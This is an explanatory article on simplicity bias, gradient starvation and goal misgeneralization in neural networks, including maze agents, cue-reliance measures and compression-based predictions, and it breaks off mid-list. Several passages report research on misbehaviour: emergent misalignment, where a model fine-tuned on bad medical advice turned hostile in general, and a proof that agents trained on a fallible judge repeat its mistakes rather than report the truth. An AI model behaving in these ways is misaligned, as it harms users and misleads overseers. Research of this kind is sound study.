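# Simplicity bias, gradient starvation, and whether trained networks rely on one cue or several

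## What it means for a network to use one cue or several

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs match a set of examples, but the examples often don't determine which properties of the input the outputs must depend on. If every wolf in a set of photographs stands in snow, a network can label the wolves correctly from the animal, the snow, or both. A *cue* is a property of the input that predicts the right label. The *target* is the cue the designer meant the network to use, and a *proxy* is another cue that coincides with the target in training.

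Research on which cue a network learns to use often draws on two ideas. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find functions that are simple in some stated sense. *Gradient starvation* occurs when the learning signal for one cue weakens because another cue already fits the examples. Both would lead a network to depend on fewer cues than the data contain, though some trained networks depend on several.

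In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a network that chooses moves in a maze, by rewarding it whenever it reached a yellow diagonal line. When they then placed it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem. The training rewards were consistent with seeking either lines or yellow things, so whether this behaviour is a success or a failure depends on which the designer wanted. If the designer wanted lines, it is *goal misgeneralization*, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

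### A model with two cues

A few lines of arithmetic capture the problem. Treat each object or patch of floor in the maze as one example, with label *y* = +1 if it is the goal and −1 if it is not. Let *s1* be +1 for yellow things and −1 for everything else, and let *s2* be +1 for line-shaped things and −1 for everything else. The network computes

score = *c1*·*s1* + *c2*·*s2*

and treats the object as the goal if the score is positive. The coefficients *c1* and *c2* give the network's *reliance* on each cue, the degree to which changing the cue changes the output. In training the goal is always a yellow line and nothing else is yellow or line-shaped, so *s1* = *s2* = *y* on every example and the score collapses to (*c1* + *c2*)·*y*.

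Networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly works out which way to move each weight to reduce the error, then moves them all a small step that way. For classifiers, the usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible label, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities. With two labels, only the difference between the logits matters, and the score above can stand for that difference. The margin is the correct label's logit minus the other label's, which here is *y* times the score.

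On every training example the margin is therefore *c1* + *c2*, and the loss is ln(1 + e^−(*c1* + *c2*)). A network with coefficients (1, 0) uses only colour, one with (0, 1) uses only shape, and one with (0.5, 0.5) weighs them equally. All three have a margin of 1 and a loss of about 0.31, as does a network with (2, −1), in which a line shape counts *against* an object. The four losses are equal because they depend only on the sum of the coefficients.

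A *conflict case* is an input on which the target and the proxy indicate different outputs. The yellow gem is a conflict case with *s1* = +1 and *s2* = −1, so its score is the difference *c1* − *c2*, which determines the network's output.

| Rule | Yellow line (training) | Yellow gem | Red line | Yellow object, shape hidden (*s2* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
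| Shape only (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Colour in some mazes, shape in others | 1 | 1 or −1 | −1 or 1 | 1 or 0 |

The top two rows show *exclusive use*, in which the output depends on one predictive cue and the other has no effect. The third shows *redundant use*, in which the output depends on several cues, each of which would have sufficed in training. Networks can fall anywhere between these two cases. For example, a network at (0.9, 0.1) picks the gem every time, with a margin of 0.8 over "not the goal", and anyone who recorded only its choices would conclude that it used only colour.

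In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) measured how much networks rely on each of two cues. They trained networks on generated data containing both cues, then tested each network on a grid of 900 combinations of cue values, including many in which the cues pointed to different labels. Their reliance score compares how closely the network's decisions track each cue. They also distinguished two properties that earlier work had conflated: *predictivity*, how often a cue gives the right label, and *availability*, how easily a network can extract it. Both cues in the yellow-line model have a predictivity of 1, so a network's preference for one over the other can come from a difference in availability but not in predictivity.

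The last row of the table is *context-dependent use*. Let *k* be 1 in some situations and 0 in others, and let the network's score be *k*·*s1* + (1 − *k*)·*s2*. Since the cues agree in training, this rule fits the training examples as well as any other. If the two kinds of situation are equally common, the network's decisions match colour and shape equally often on average, so a reliance score that subtracts one match rate from the other is near zero, as it is for the even split. But in any single conflict case, this network's score favours one cue's answer, while the evenly split network's score is tied.

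In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found this sort of behaviour in another of Langosco's agents, trained on mazes where a piece of cheese was always in the top-right corner region. They ran it on about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. They could predict its choice with 82% accuracy from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from that square, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps. Context therefore matters, but the three distances leave much of the agent's behaviour unexplained.

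### Encoding a cue and relying on it

A network *encodes* a cue if the cue is present in its activations, the values its internal units take while it processes an input. Researchers usually test for this by training a probe, a small classifier, to read the cue off the activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a successful probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the network's decisions depend on it.

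A network can encode a good deal of information that its task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one of these networks with about 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did no better on a network trained on ordinary pairs. Most of this information came from pretrained word representations. When a network of the same design started with random ones, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 61%.

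Removing the encoded information is a more direct test. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to close nested brackets in the right order. They could read the nesting depth from the activations with probes, but deleting the directions that carried it had little effect on accuracy. Blocking the single internal link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further experiments suggest that depth information helps to compute that link, so although the signal they deleted was encoded but unused, the networks may use depth in another form.

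The reverse mismatch also occurs in image networks that count objects. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that overwriting some internal positions changed the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count there. So probing the maze agent's activations for line shape would not establish whether shape affects the agent's behavior, whether the probe succeeded or failed.

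The number of cues a network relies on can also differ from the number of units that carry them. In the cheese-seeking agent, Mini and colleagues found that eleven of the 128 channels (grids of activations) at one layer tracked the cheese's position. When they overwrote all eleven with values from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The eleven channels mostly carry the same cue. Conversely, a network could rely on both yellowness and line shape through a single unit that adds them up.

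### Two causes, each sufficient

Redundancy also causes problems for the most natural test of a cause, which is to remove it and see what changes. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with a standard example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this *causal overdetermination*, meaning that two causes are present and each is enough to produce the effect.

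*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes about the smallest network whose parts overdetermine its output. The input is 0 or 1, two units *A* and *B* both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output stays correct if either unit alone is switched off, so a search for its smallest explanation ends in a tie between "*A*" and "*B*". Forcing the units on, one at a time, rules out both explanations. When the input is 0, forcing *A* to 1 changes the output to 1, which could not happen if *B* alone determined the output. Forcing *B* to 1 rules out *A* alone in the same way. Both units therefore affect the output, but they carry the same cue, so the network still relies on one property of its input.

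How common overdetermination is in real networks depends on how strictly one defines it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) uses the term as a synonym for redundancy and describes it as ubiquitous. A year earlier, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of truly redundant simultaneous causes in a large language model, and expected that several causes of one effect would usually add up, each making a measurable contribution. Judging by the two-cue model, they may be describing different outputs. At (0.5, 0.5), hiding the shape of a yellow line lowers the score from 1 to 0.5. The score stays positive, so the *decision* is overdetermined, but the *score* is a sum in which each cue's contribution can be measured. An experimenter who records only the chosen label will therefore miss a cue that a change in the margin would reveal.

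Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected groups of twelve neurons in three small language models. Overwriting such a group made the model answer a two-step riddle with the intermediate name ("Simba") instead of the final one ("Scar"). Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group reversed the margin between the two names, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This is close to the reverse of the two rocks, because interfering with either subset is enough to change the outcome. In these cases, "the neurons responsible for the answer" still doesn't identify a single set, even though the neurons' effects were close to additive.

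### Three ways the question can lack an answer

The question "Did it learn yellow or line?" may have no answer because of the training data, the training recipe, or the finished network. The remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

*The data may not favour either cue.* If *s1* equals *s2* on every example, a million more examples of the same kind won't help distinguish them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) observes that the training objective does not constrain behaviour outside the training distribution, and several hypotheses remain plausible. Data can also favour the wrong cue. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected information that the photograph lacked,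 so ignoring them could have reduced accuracy. In the yellow-line case, by contrast, the data favour neither cue, although a particular network trained on them may still follow colour alone.

*The same recipe may produce networks that rely on different cues on different runs.* A recipe fixes the data, the network's architecture and settings such as weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero at each step, and dropout, which sets a random share of inputs or units to zero at each step. It does not usually fix the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline *underspecified* when it can return many networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, and they found that networks trained with different seeds but otherwise identically could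 learn different shortcuts. In the yellow-line setting, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that changing only the seed could change which object an agent sought.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) compares 270 small transformers trained to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Every training string either was properly nested or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or just by counting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings with equal counts in the wrong order, some followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule, depending on depth, weight decay and seed. A few single-layer networks judged these unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone.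 They cannot have used this rule on the familiar strings, because it misjudges half of the negative examples. The cue these networks use therefore depends on the context, which ordinary test data never reveal.

Even a single run may not settle on one rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes training runs in which language models, given similarly ambiguous data, switched between rules while their accuracy on familiar data held steady. Which rule such a network learned then depends partly on when training stopped. When a training recipe varies in this way, we can only report a frequency, such as the share of runs that follow colour. The question may still have a clear answer for one saved network.

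*The finished network may use both cues.* In that case, neither new training runs nor a closer look will reveal a single cue. At exactly (0.5, 0.5), the gem and the red line both score zero. A real network will rarely tie exactly, and small remaining influences, such as the background texture, can decide each case. "Yellow" itself may be more than one cue, since a screen makes yellow from red and green light. Many of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents showed no strong preference between a red line and a green one, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek read as a sign that those agents had learned through both colour channels. An accurate account of such an agent describes how much each cue contributes, and in which situations.

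## Checking whether the training data separate the target from the proxy

The training data are the easiest place to start, because checking them doesn't require a trained network. For each suspected proxy, one counts the conflict cases among the training examples. If there are none, the data cannot separate the target from that proxy, and even a few may not be enough.

*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) describes a check of this kind on Wikipedia text in English, German, Russian and Japanese. The researchers wanted to know whether language models learn grammatical rules based on sentence structure or on word order alone. They used an automatic parser to sort the sentences into those that fit both kinds of rule and those that support only the structural kind. They then built two training sets of equal length for each language, one of which left out the second group.

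In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, the check applies to situations instead of labelled examples. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) use the example of a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. They call a maze *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training in such a maze never penalises a mouse for taking the best route to the corner.

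### Goal-environment ambiguity

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define the case in which training cannot separate two goals at all. An objective *U* gives a score to each outcome, and a policy is optimal for *U* if no other policy has a higher expected score. Training uses a set *S* of distributions, each of which specifies how likely different situations are. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between *U* and another objective *V* if, for every distribution σ in *S*,

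optimal policies for *U* under σ = optimal policies for *V* under σ.

The yellow-line mazes fit this definition. If *U* rewards reaching a line and *V* rewards reaching something yellow, the same routes are optimal for both in every training maze.

The definition requires the two sets of policies to be identical, which is slightly stricter than a check of the data needs to be. Suppose a maze contains two equally distant pieces of cheese, one of them in the corner, and either earns the full reward. Going to the other piece is optimal for "find cheese" but not for "go to the corner", so the sets differ and the maze isn't ambiguous under this definition. But a mouse that always goes to the corner still earns the full reward. The definition that Abdel Sadek and colleagues use covers this case, because it requires only that pursuing the proxy perfectly never reduces the reward.

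Friedl and colleagues prove that ambiguity can lead to goal misgeneralization under two further conditions. The first is that the objectives diverge substantially, meaning that under some distribution outside training, every policy that is optimal for *V* does very badly on *U*. The second is that the training method may return any agent that is optimal on the training distributions. In the proof, an agent pursues *V* optimally everywhere. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for *U*, so the training method may return it, and it then does very badly on *U* outside training. Chang and Geng (2026) make a related point about causal reasoning in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, that a reward for correct answers cannot separate two causal models that give the same answers.

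This result means that developers cannot guarantee the agent will pursue *U*. It does not show that training will produce the wrong agent, or that the two outcomes are equally likely. Friedl and colleagues count a training method as indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may return either. If a developer knew that a certain method always produced line-seeking agents, the result would not apply to that method, even though the mazes would be just as ambiguous.

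Ambiguity is especially hard to remove when the labels come from a fallible judge. Friedl and colleagues describe an agent that learns from an engineer's verdicts to say whether code is correct. If all the training verdicts are right, "is this code correct?" and "would the engineer call it correct?" have the same answers on the training data. The answers differ only on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Adding such code to the training set would create conflict cases, but the engineer would label them wrongly, in favour of the proxy. Friedl and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that if the judge makes predictable mistakes in training, every optimal agent will reproduce the judge's verdicts instead of reporting the truth. Checking the training data therefore means counting the conflict cases and confirming that their labels follow the target.

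### What determines the outcome when the data are ambiguous

A network trained on ambiguous data may still strongly prefer one cue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a simplified maze, changing only the random seed, and most of the agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem. They suggest that agents that had learned to detect yellow mainly through the screen's green channel preferred the green line, while those that had used the red channel preferred the gem. They attribute the difference between the red-line and green-line results to the background textures, which were not spread evenly across the colour channels. With plain black backgrounds, the results were much more alike. So the backgrounds in the training images, which had nothing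 to do with the reward, probably influenced which cue the agents used.

Something similar happens when networks learn to turn statements into questions. Given "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", a network can move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or it can move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules move "does". They give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main one is "does". In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, all the question examples in training fit both rules, but the networks were also trained to copy sentences word for word. When none of the copied sentences had a clause in the middle like "who doesn't sing", all 50 runs failed to learn the main-clause rule. When all of them had one, the networks strongly favoured that rule. The copied sentences largely determined which rule the networks used for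 questions, even though they included no questions and so no cases where the two rules conflict.

The training task also matters. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on the same ambiguous question data in five ways. Networks trained to predict every word, including the words of the original statement, picked the right auxiliary in about 75% of conflict cases on average, and some runs reached 100%. None of the other four methods, which scored the network only on the question or part of it, produced a perfect run at the standard network size.

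Ahuja and colleagues also found both rules inside a single network. Partway through training, one network followed the structural rule in 30% of conflict cases. They switched off different sets of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. With one set off, the network followed the structural rule every time, and with another set off, it never did but still got the familiar questions right. After they added 10,000 conflict cases to the 100,000 training examples, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed the first-auxiliary rule.

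What a large language model learned in earlier training also influences which rule it learns from new examples. In the blog post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, researchers trained a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The examples fit both "give bad advice about medicine" and "behave badly in general". The model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, but it also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 40% of general questions, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. To get a model that misbehaved only on medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to misbehaving in general.

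The accompanying paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, reports that the general solution also had a lower loss, even though both rules call for the same answers to medical questions. One explanation, suggested in the discussion under the post, is that a model with the narrow rule must first judge whether a question is medical, and any doubt lowers the probability it gives to the training answer. If so, two rules that agree on every example can differ in loss when a network implements them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports further evidence that the starting model matters. The model's activations on the test questions before narrow training could predict how well-aligned its answers would be afterwards.

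These experiments also show how easy it is to overlook a proxy, which matters because a check for conflict cases covers only the proxies that someone has thought of. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of well-behaved examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of this effect to an artefact in response lengths. Once they evened out the lengths while keeping the content, further training could make the models misaligned again, and the cycle could repeat.

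### When the proxy is occasionally wrong

Most real proxies are imperfect, so a large dataset will usually contain some conflict cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that a few such cases may not be enough to rule out the proxy. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and one maze in a thousand has its cheese away from the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner then gets an average reward at most 0.001 below the best possible. If training stops within 0.001 of the best possible average, it may produce this mouse. Like the result on ambiguity, this shows only that the wrong outcome is possible.

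Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict which cue a network will use, and how much data it takes to change that. They treat learning as compression. Suppose a sender has to transmit the training labels to a receiver who already has the inputs. The sender first describes a rule for predicting the labels, then sends the labels in a code that is shorter the better the rule predicts them. The total cost is

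total bits = *L* + *N*·*h*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of examples, and *h* is the average number of bits per label once the receiver has the rule. If the rule gives the correct label a probability *q*, that label costs −log₂ *q* bits, so a certain label costs nothing and a coin flip costs one bit. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

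When *N* is small, *L* makes up most of the total and the simplest rule wins. As *N* grows, accuracy matters more. If the target's rule takes Δ*L* more bits to describe than the proxy's but saves Δ*h* bits per label, the ideal learner switches to the target at

*N* = Δ*L* / Δ*h*.

For example, suppose the target always predicts the label but takes 5,000 more bits to describe than the proxy, which is wrong on 1% of examples. The best rule that uses only the proxy gives a probability of 0.99 to the label the proxy indicates. Under this rule, encoding a label takes about 0.0145 bits when the proxy is right and about 6.64 bits when it is wrong, for an average of 0.081 bits. With the target, the labels take no bits to encode, so the target gives the shorter total description after about 62,000 examples.

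| Proxy is wrong on | Bits wasted per example | Switch to target near | Conflict cases by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 11,000 examples | 1,100 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 62,000 examples | 620 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 440,000 examples | 440 |
| 0% | 0 | never | 0 |

As the proxy becomes more reliable, the switch requires fewer conflict cases, because each one is more surprising and takes more bits to encode. But conflict cases also become so rare that the total number of examples needed still rises steeply. Deliberately adding conflict cases would therefore make the switch happen after fewer examples.

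The bottom row differs from the others because the proxy is always right. It would be hard to tell apart by accuracy from a proxy that is right 99.9% of the time, but the less accurate proxy needs extra bits to encode the labels it gets wrong. When both cues are perfect, the 5,000-bit difference in description length never shrinks, so the ideal learner keeps using the simpler cue however much data it gets. It also has no reason to use both, since describing a second cue takes bits and saves none. The account therefore predicts that the learner will use only one of two perfectly correlated cues if their description lengths differ, and makes no prediction if the lengths are the same.

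A learner that follows the proxy can't avoid the problem by memorising the examples where the proxy fails, because specifying which 1% of a large dataset those are takes about 0.081 bits per example, as much as memorising them would save.

### Testing the account

The formula requires *L*, the length of the shortest description of a rule. Nobody can compute this length in general, so Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns. They shuffle every cue except one, so that only that cue predicts the label, and train networks on larger and larger samples. For each new label, they count how many more bits the partly trained networks need to encode it than the final network needs, and they add up these differences. A cue that networks learn from a few examples has a small *L*. *L* is therefore close to a measurement, in bits, of what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

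Marty and colleagues tested the predictions on images of handwritten digits, using the task of classifying each digit as below 5 or not. Digit shape was the target. In one experiment, shape always gave the right label, and the digit's colour (red or green) matched it 75% of the time. Colour was the simpler cue, so the account predicted that networks would rely on it at first and switch to shape given enough data. They trained small networks on samples of many sizes, and measured reliance on a cue by shuffling it across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell.

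The networks switched close to the predicted point. Marty and colleagues then varied how reliable and how complex the cues were, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted and observed switch points across all these settings. When they made colour less reliable, networks stopped using it sooner, as the formula implies.

This is good evidence for the formula within a narrow range. All the networks were of one small type, and the non-zero conflict rates listed for the colour cue start at 2%, so the 1% and 0.1% rows of the table above are extrapolations. The predictions also depend on training the same kind of network on each cue separately. The experiment shows that learning speeds measured one cue at a time can predict which cue a network relies on when both are available. That is useful, but it doesn't establish that networks minimise description length.

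Unlike the ideal learner, which drops one cue entirely when it adopts the other, the networks shifted gradually and relied on both for a while. Marty and colleagues note that their candidate rules each use a separate set of cues, whereas a real learner may do better by combining several partly reliable ones. Near a switch point, a network may therefore rely on more than one cue, even if the data contain plenty of conflict cases.

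### When more data favours the wrong cue

A proxy can also predict the training labels better than the target does. In a second experiment, Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, so digit shape could predict at most 85% of them correctly. Colour now agreed with the label in only half of the images, which made it useless on its own. But each image also had a watermark, a pattern of pixels along its right edge, that showed whether its colour agreed with its label. A network that memorised the 100 watermarks could combine them with colour to predict every label, including the flipped ones.

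Shape was the simpler cue here, but the watermarks were more accurate. As the amount of data grew, the networks first relied more on shape, then shifted to the watermarks. A shape-only rule needs about 0.61 more bits to encode each label than the watermark rule does, so if the watermark rule took 5,000 more bits to describe, the ideal learner would abandon shape after about 8,200 examples. Using more watermarks increases the number of bits needed to memorise them, which should delay the switch.

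Whether more data helps therefore depends on which cue better predicts the *training labels*. If the target does, the network relies on the proxy only below some minimum amount of data. If a more complex proxy does, the network relies on the proxy above some maximum amount, and Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the data can then protect against this. Some datasets may have both limits. The labels in the conflict cases show which cue is more predictive. If they mostly follow the proxy, collecting more of the same data will make the network rely on it more.

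### Ideal compressors and trained networks

Gradient descent doesn't search directly for the shortest description and can miss it. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started with small networks that already solved a task perfectly, such as predicting strings in which a run of *a*'s precedes an equally long run of *b*'s. They then trained these networks further by gradient descent, with or without a penalty on large weights. In every case the networks drifted away from the perfect solution and did worse on test strings. A search that used random mutation and selection to minimise description length usually kept the perfect networks or found more compact ones that did almost as well.

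That comparison changes both the quantity being minimised and the search method, though the mutation search also tended to lose the perfect networks when it used the ordinary penalties. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, separate the two more clearly. They devised a measure of description length for transformers that can be used with gradient descent, and built a compact solution to an algorithmic task by hand. The solution scored well on their measure and generalised well. But standard training methods, starting from random weights and minimising the same measure, failed to find anything like it. Both papers show that a short description can exist without training reaching it. They concern exact algorithms, though, which are probably harder to find than a rule based on colour or digit shape, so they don't contradict the results on digits.

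A difference in description length, such as the 5,000 bits in the example, also has no single correct value. Shaw and colleagues explain that the length of the shortest program for a rule varies with the programming language by up to a constant. The constant becomes negligible with enough data, but it could easily outweigh a 5,000-bit difference in a dataset of ordinary size. Marty and colleagues likewise define *L* relative to a particular learner, and suggest that pretraining reduces the number of bits needed to describe complex rules. If pretraining reduced the gap in the example from 5,000 bits to 500, the switch at a 1% conflict rate would come at about 6,200 examples instead of 62,000.

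A crossover estimate therefore applies only to the training recipe it was measured on. Even with that recipe, training on more examples than the estimate doesn't prove that the network has switched to the more complex cue, since some networks keep relying on a noisy simple cue when a perfect but more complex one is available.

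## How a quickly learned cue cuts off the learning signal for others

Description length predicts which rule an ideal learner would end up with, but it doesn't explain how gradient descent comes to neglect a cue that predicts the labels well. The usual explanation is gradient starvation, in which a network learns little about other cues from examples it already classifies confidently using one cue.

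### The signal shrinks as the margin grows

The loss on an example with margin *m*, ln(1 + e^−*m*), has the slope −σ(−*m*), where

σ(−*m*) = 1 / (1 + e^*m*)

is the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label. The gradient for every weight contains this factor, so it scales everything the network learns from the example. At a margin of 0 the factor is 0.5. At a margin of 5 it is about 0.0067, which makes the signal about 75 times weaker than at the start. The factor depends only on the total margin, whichever cue produced it.

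To see what this does to two cues, return to the yellow line and suppose that colour reaches the network as a larger number than shape. The inputs are 3·*s1* and 1·*s2*, with weights *w1* and *w2*. Since both cues equal the label in training, every example has the margin

*m* = 3·*w1* + 1·*w2*.

Each step of gradient descent raises *w1* in proportion to 3·σ(−*m*) and *w2* in proportion to 1·σ(−*m*). If both start at zero, *w1* is always three times *w2*. The input for colour is also three times as large, so colour contributes nine times as much to the margin as shape does. When the total margin reaches 5, colour supplies 4.5 and shape 0.5.

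These are the proportions of the (0.9, 0.1) network described earlier. How much shape lost to colour becomes clear if the same network trains for the same time with only one of the cues present:

| Cues present in training | Margin from colour | Margin from shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Colour only | 4.9 | – | 4.9 |
| Shape only | – | 2.6 | 2.6 |

Colour reduces shape's contribution to the margin by about 2.1, while shape reduces colour's by only 0.4. Shape, the weaker cue, keeps contributing more as long as training continues, but the growth soon becomes too slow to matter. For shape to contribute 2.6 alongside colour, the total margin would have to reach 26, which takes more than a billion times as much training as reaching 5.

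The shrinking signal determines the total at which learning stalls, but it does not produce the 9-to-1 split. Both weights share the factor σ(−*m*), so another loss that depends only on the margin would divide the contributions the same way.

### The origin of the term

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) coined the term "gradient starvation" in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for a slightly different case, in which one cue is rarer than the other. Every example of a class contains the first cue, but only a fraction *f* contains the second. Neither cue appears in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class.

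They analysed a network with one hidden layer under strong assumptions, including that examples from different classes activate different units at the start. Training stops once the network classifies every example of the class with some required confidence. Their theorem implies that, for an input containing only the rarer cue, the network's margin is at most its margin for the common cue alone multiplied by the fraction of examples that contain the rarer cue. If a tenth of the examples contain the rarer cue and the network is 99.99% confident about the common one, it is at most 72% confident about the rarer one. If half the examples contain it, the limit rises to 99%.

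The factor *f* comes largely from frequency, since the network updates its weight for the rarer cue on fewer examples. Starvation adds to this effect because the examples that contain the rarer cue also contain the common one, so the network has already partly fitted them. When *f* is 1, the limit equals the required confidence and the theorem no longer implies a gap. The theorem is therefore of little use for a target and a proxy that both appear in every example.

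Tachet des Combes and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs of cats and dogs. They brightened all the dogs, darkened all the cats, and trained a standard deep network. The network classified every altered photograph correctly, including ones held out from training, but got only 43.2% of the unaltered test photographs right. They concluded that it used brightness alone, because features such as whiskers appeared far less often.

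The experiment shows that brightness dominated, but accuracy on untouched photographs can't show whether the network ignored the animal completely. These photographs also vary in brightness, in ways unrelated to the animal, so a network that gave brightness nine times the influence of the animal's shape would also score close to chance. The result also doesn't show that brightness dominated because of its frequency, since brightness is very easy to extract from a picture.

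### A definition and a theorem

Two years later, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) formally defined the idea in *Gradient Starvation*. They used a linear approximation of a neural network. The approximation becomes accurate when the layers are extremely wide, because the weights then change so little during training that the output is almost a linear function of them.

Pezeshki and colleagues use a table with one row for each training example and one column for each weight. Each entry gives the change in that example's margin when that weight increases slightly. The singular value decomposition splits the table into perpendicular directions, which they call *features*. Each feature *j* has a strength *s_j* and, for each example, a number that gives the amount of that feature in the example. The network's response to feature *j*, written *z_j*, is the sum of the examples' margins, each multiplied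 by the amount of feature *j* in that example.

Let *z_j*\* be the response at the end of training. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z_j*\* / d(*s_i*²) < 0,

meaning that a stronger feature *i* leaves the network with a weaker response to feature *j*. The definition requires training to have an end point, so the loss includes a penalty on the squared weights. Without a penalty, margins on perfectly separable data would grow forever.

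Their main theorem concerns two features that are slightly mixed together. Example 1 consists almost entirely of feature 1 and example 2 almost entirely of feature 2, but each contains a small amount, of size δ, of the other:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | √(1 − δ²) | −δ |
| Example 2 | δ | √(1 − δ²) |

Theorem 2 states that if feature 1 is stronger than feature 2, it starves feature 2. This happens because example 2 contains a small amount of feature 1, so strengthening feature 1 slightly raises the margin of example 2. The higher margin weakens the learning signal from example 2, and the network learns feature 2 mostly from that example. In the approximation used for the proof, the effect is proportional to δ, so it disappears if the two features never occur in the same example.

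Pezeshki and colleagues proved this for linearized networks with two labels and two features. They also ran a small simulation with much heavier mixing (0.8 and 0.6). When they raised the first feature's strength from 2 to 6 and kept the second's at 2, the response to the second feature fell.

### Cues that always coincide

The theorem's features differ from the cues in the yellow-line problem. In the linear network with strengths 3 and 1, both cues equal the label in every example, so every row of the table is (3, 1) and the decomposition returns a single feature that combines colour and shape. The theorem compares two features, so it cannot describe how much the network relies on each of two cues that always coincide.

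The definition still makes sense when applied directly to the cues. Suppose colour has strength 3 and a weight penalty stops the network at a total margin of 5, of which shape contributes 0.5. If colour's strength were 1, the same penalty would stop the network at a total margin of about 3.7, of which shape would contribute 1.84. Strengthening colour therefore lowers shape's final contribution, as the definition requires.

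Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that classifiers trained with squared error, which penalizes the squared distance from a fixed target score, may be more robust because they lack gradient starvation. But when the cues always coincide, squared error also stops providing a learning signal once the score reaches its target, and the calculation gives the same 9-to-1 split. Strengthening colour still reduces the contribution of shape.

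### The two-moon experiment

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrated starvation with two classes of points on a plane, each forming a crescent. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to separate them. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could separate the classes with a gap of 0.1. This time the network learned a nearly straight boundary that ran close to the points, and it made little use of vertical position.

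The usual adjustments to training did not bring the second cue back. They tried:

- training for longer
- weight decay
- dropout, although it does spread reliance in some other settings
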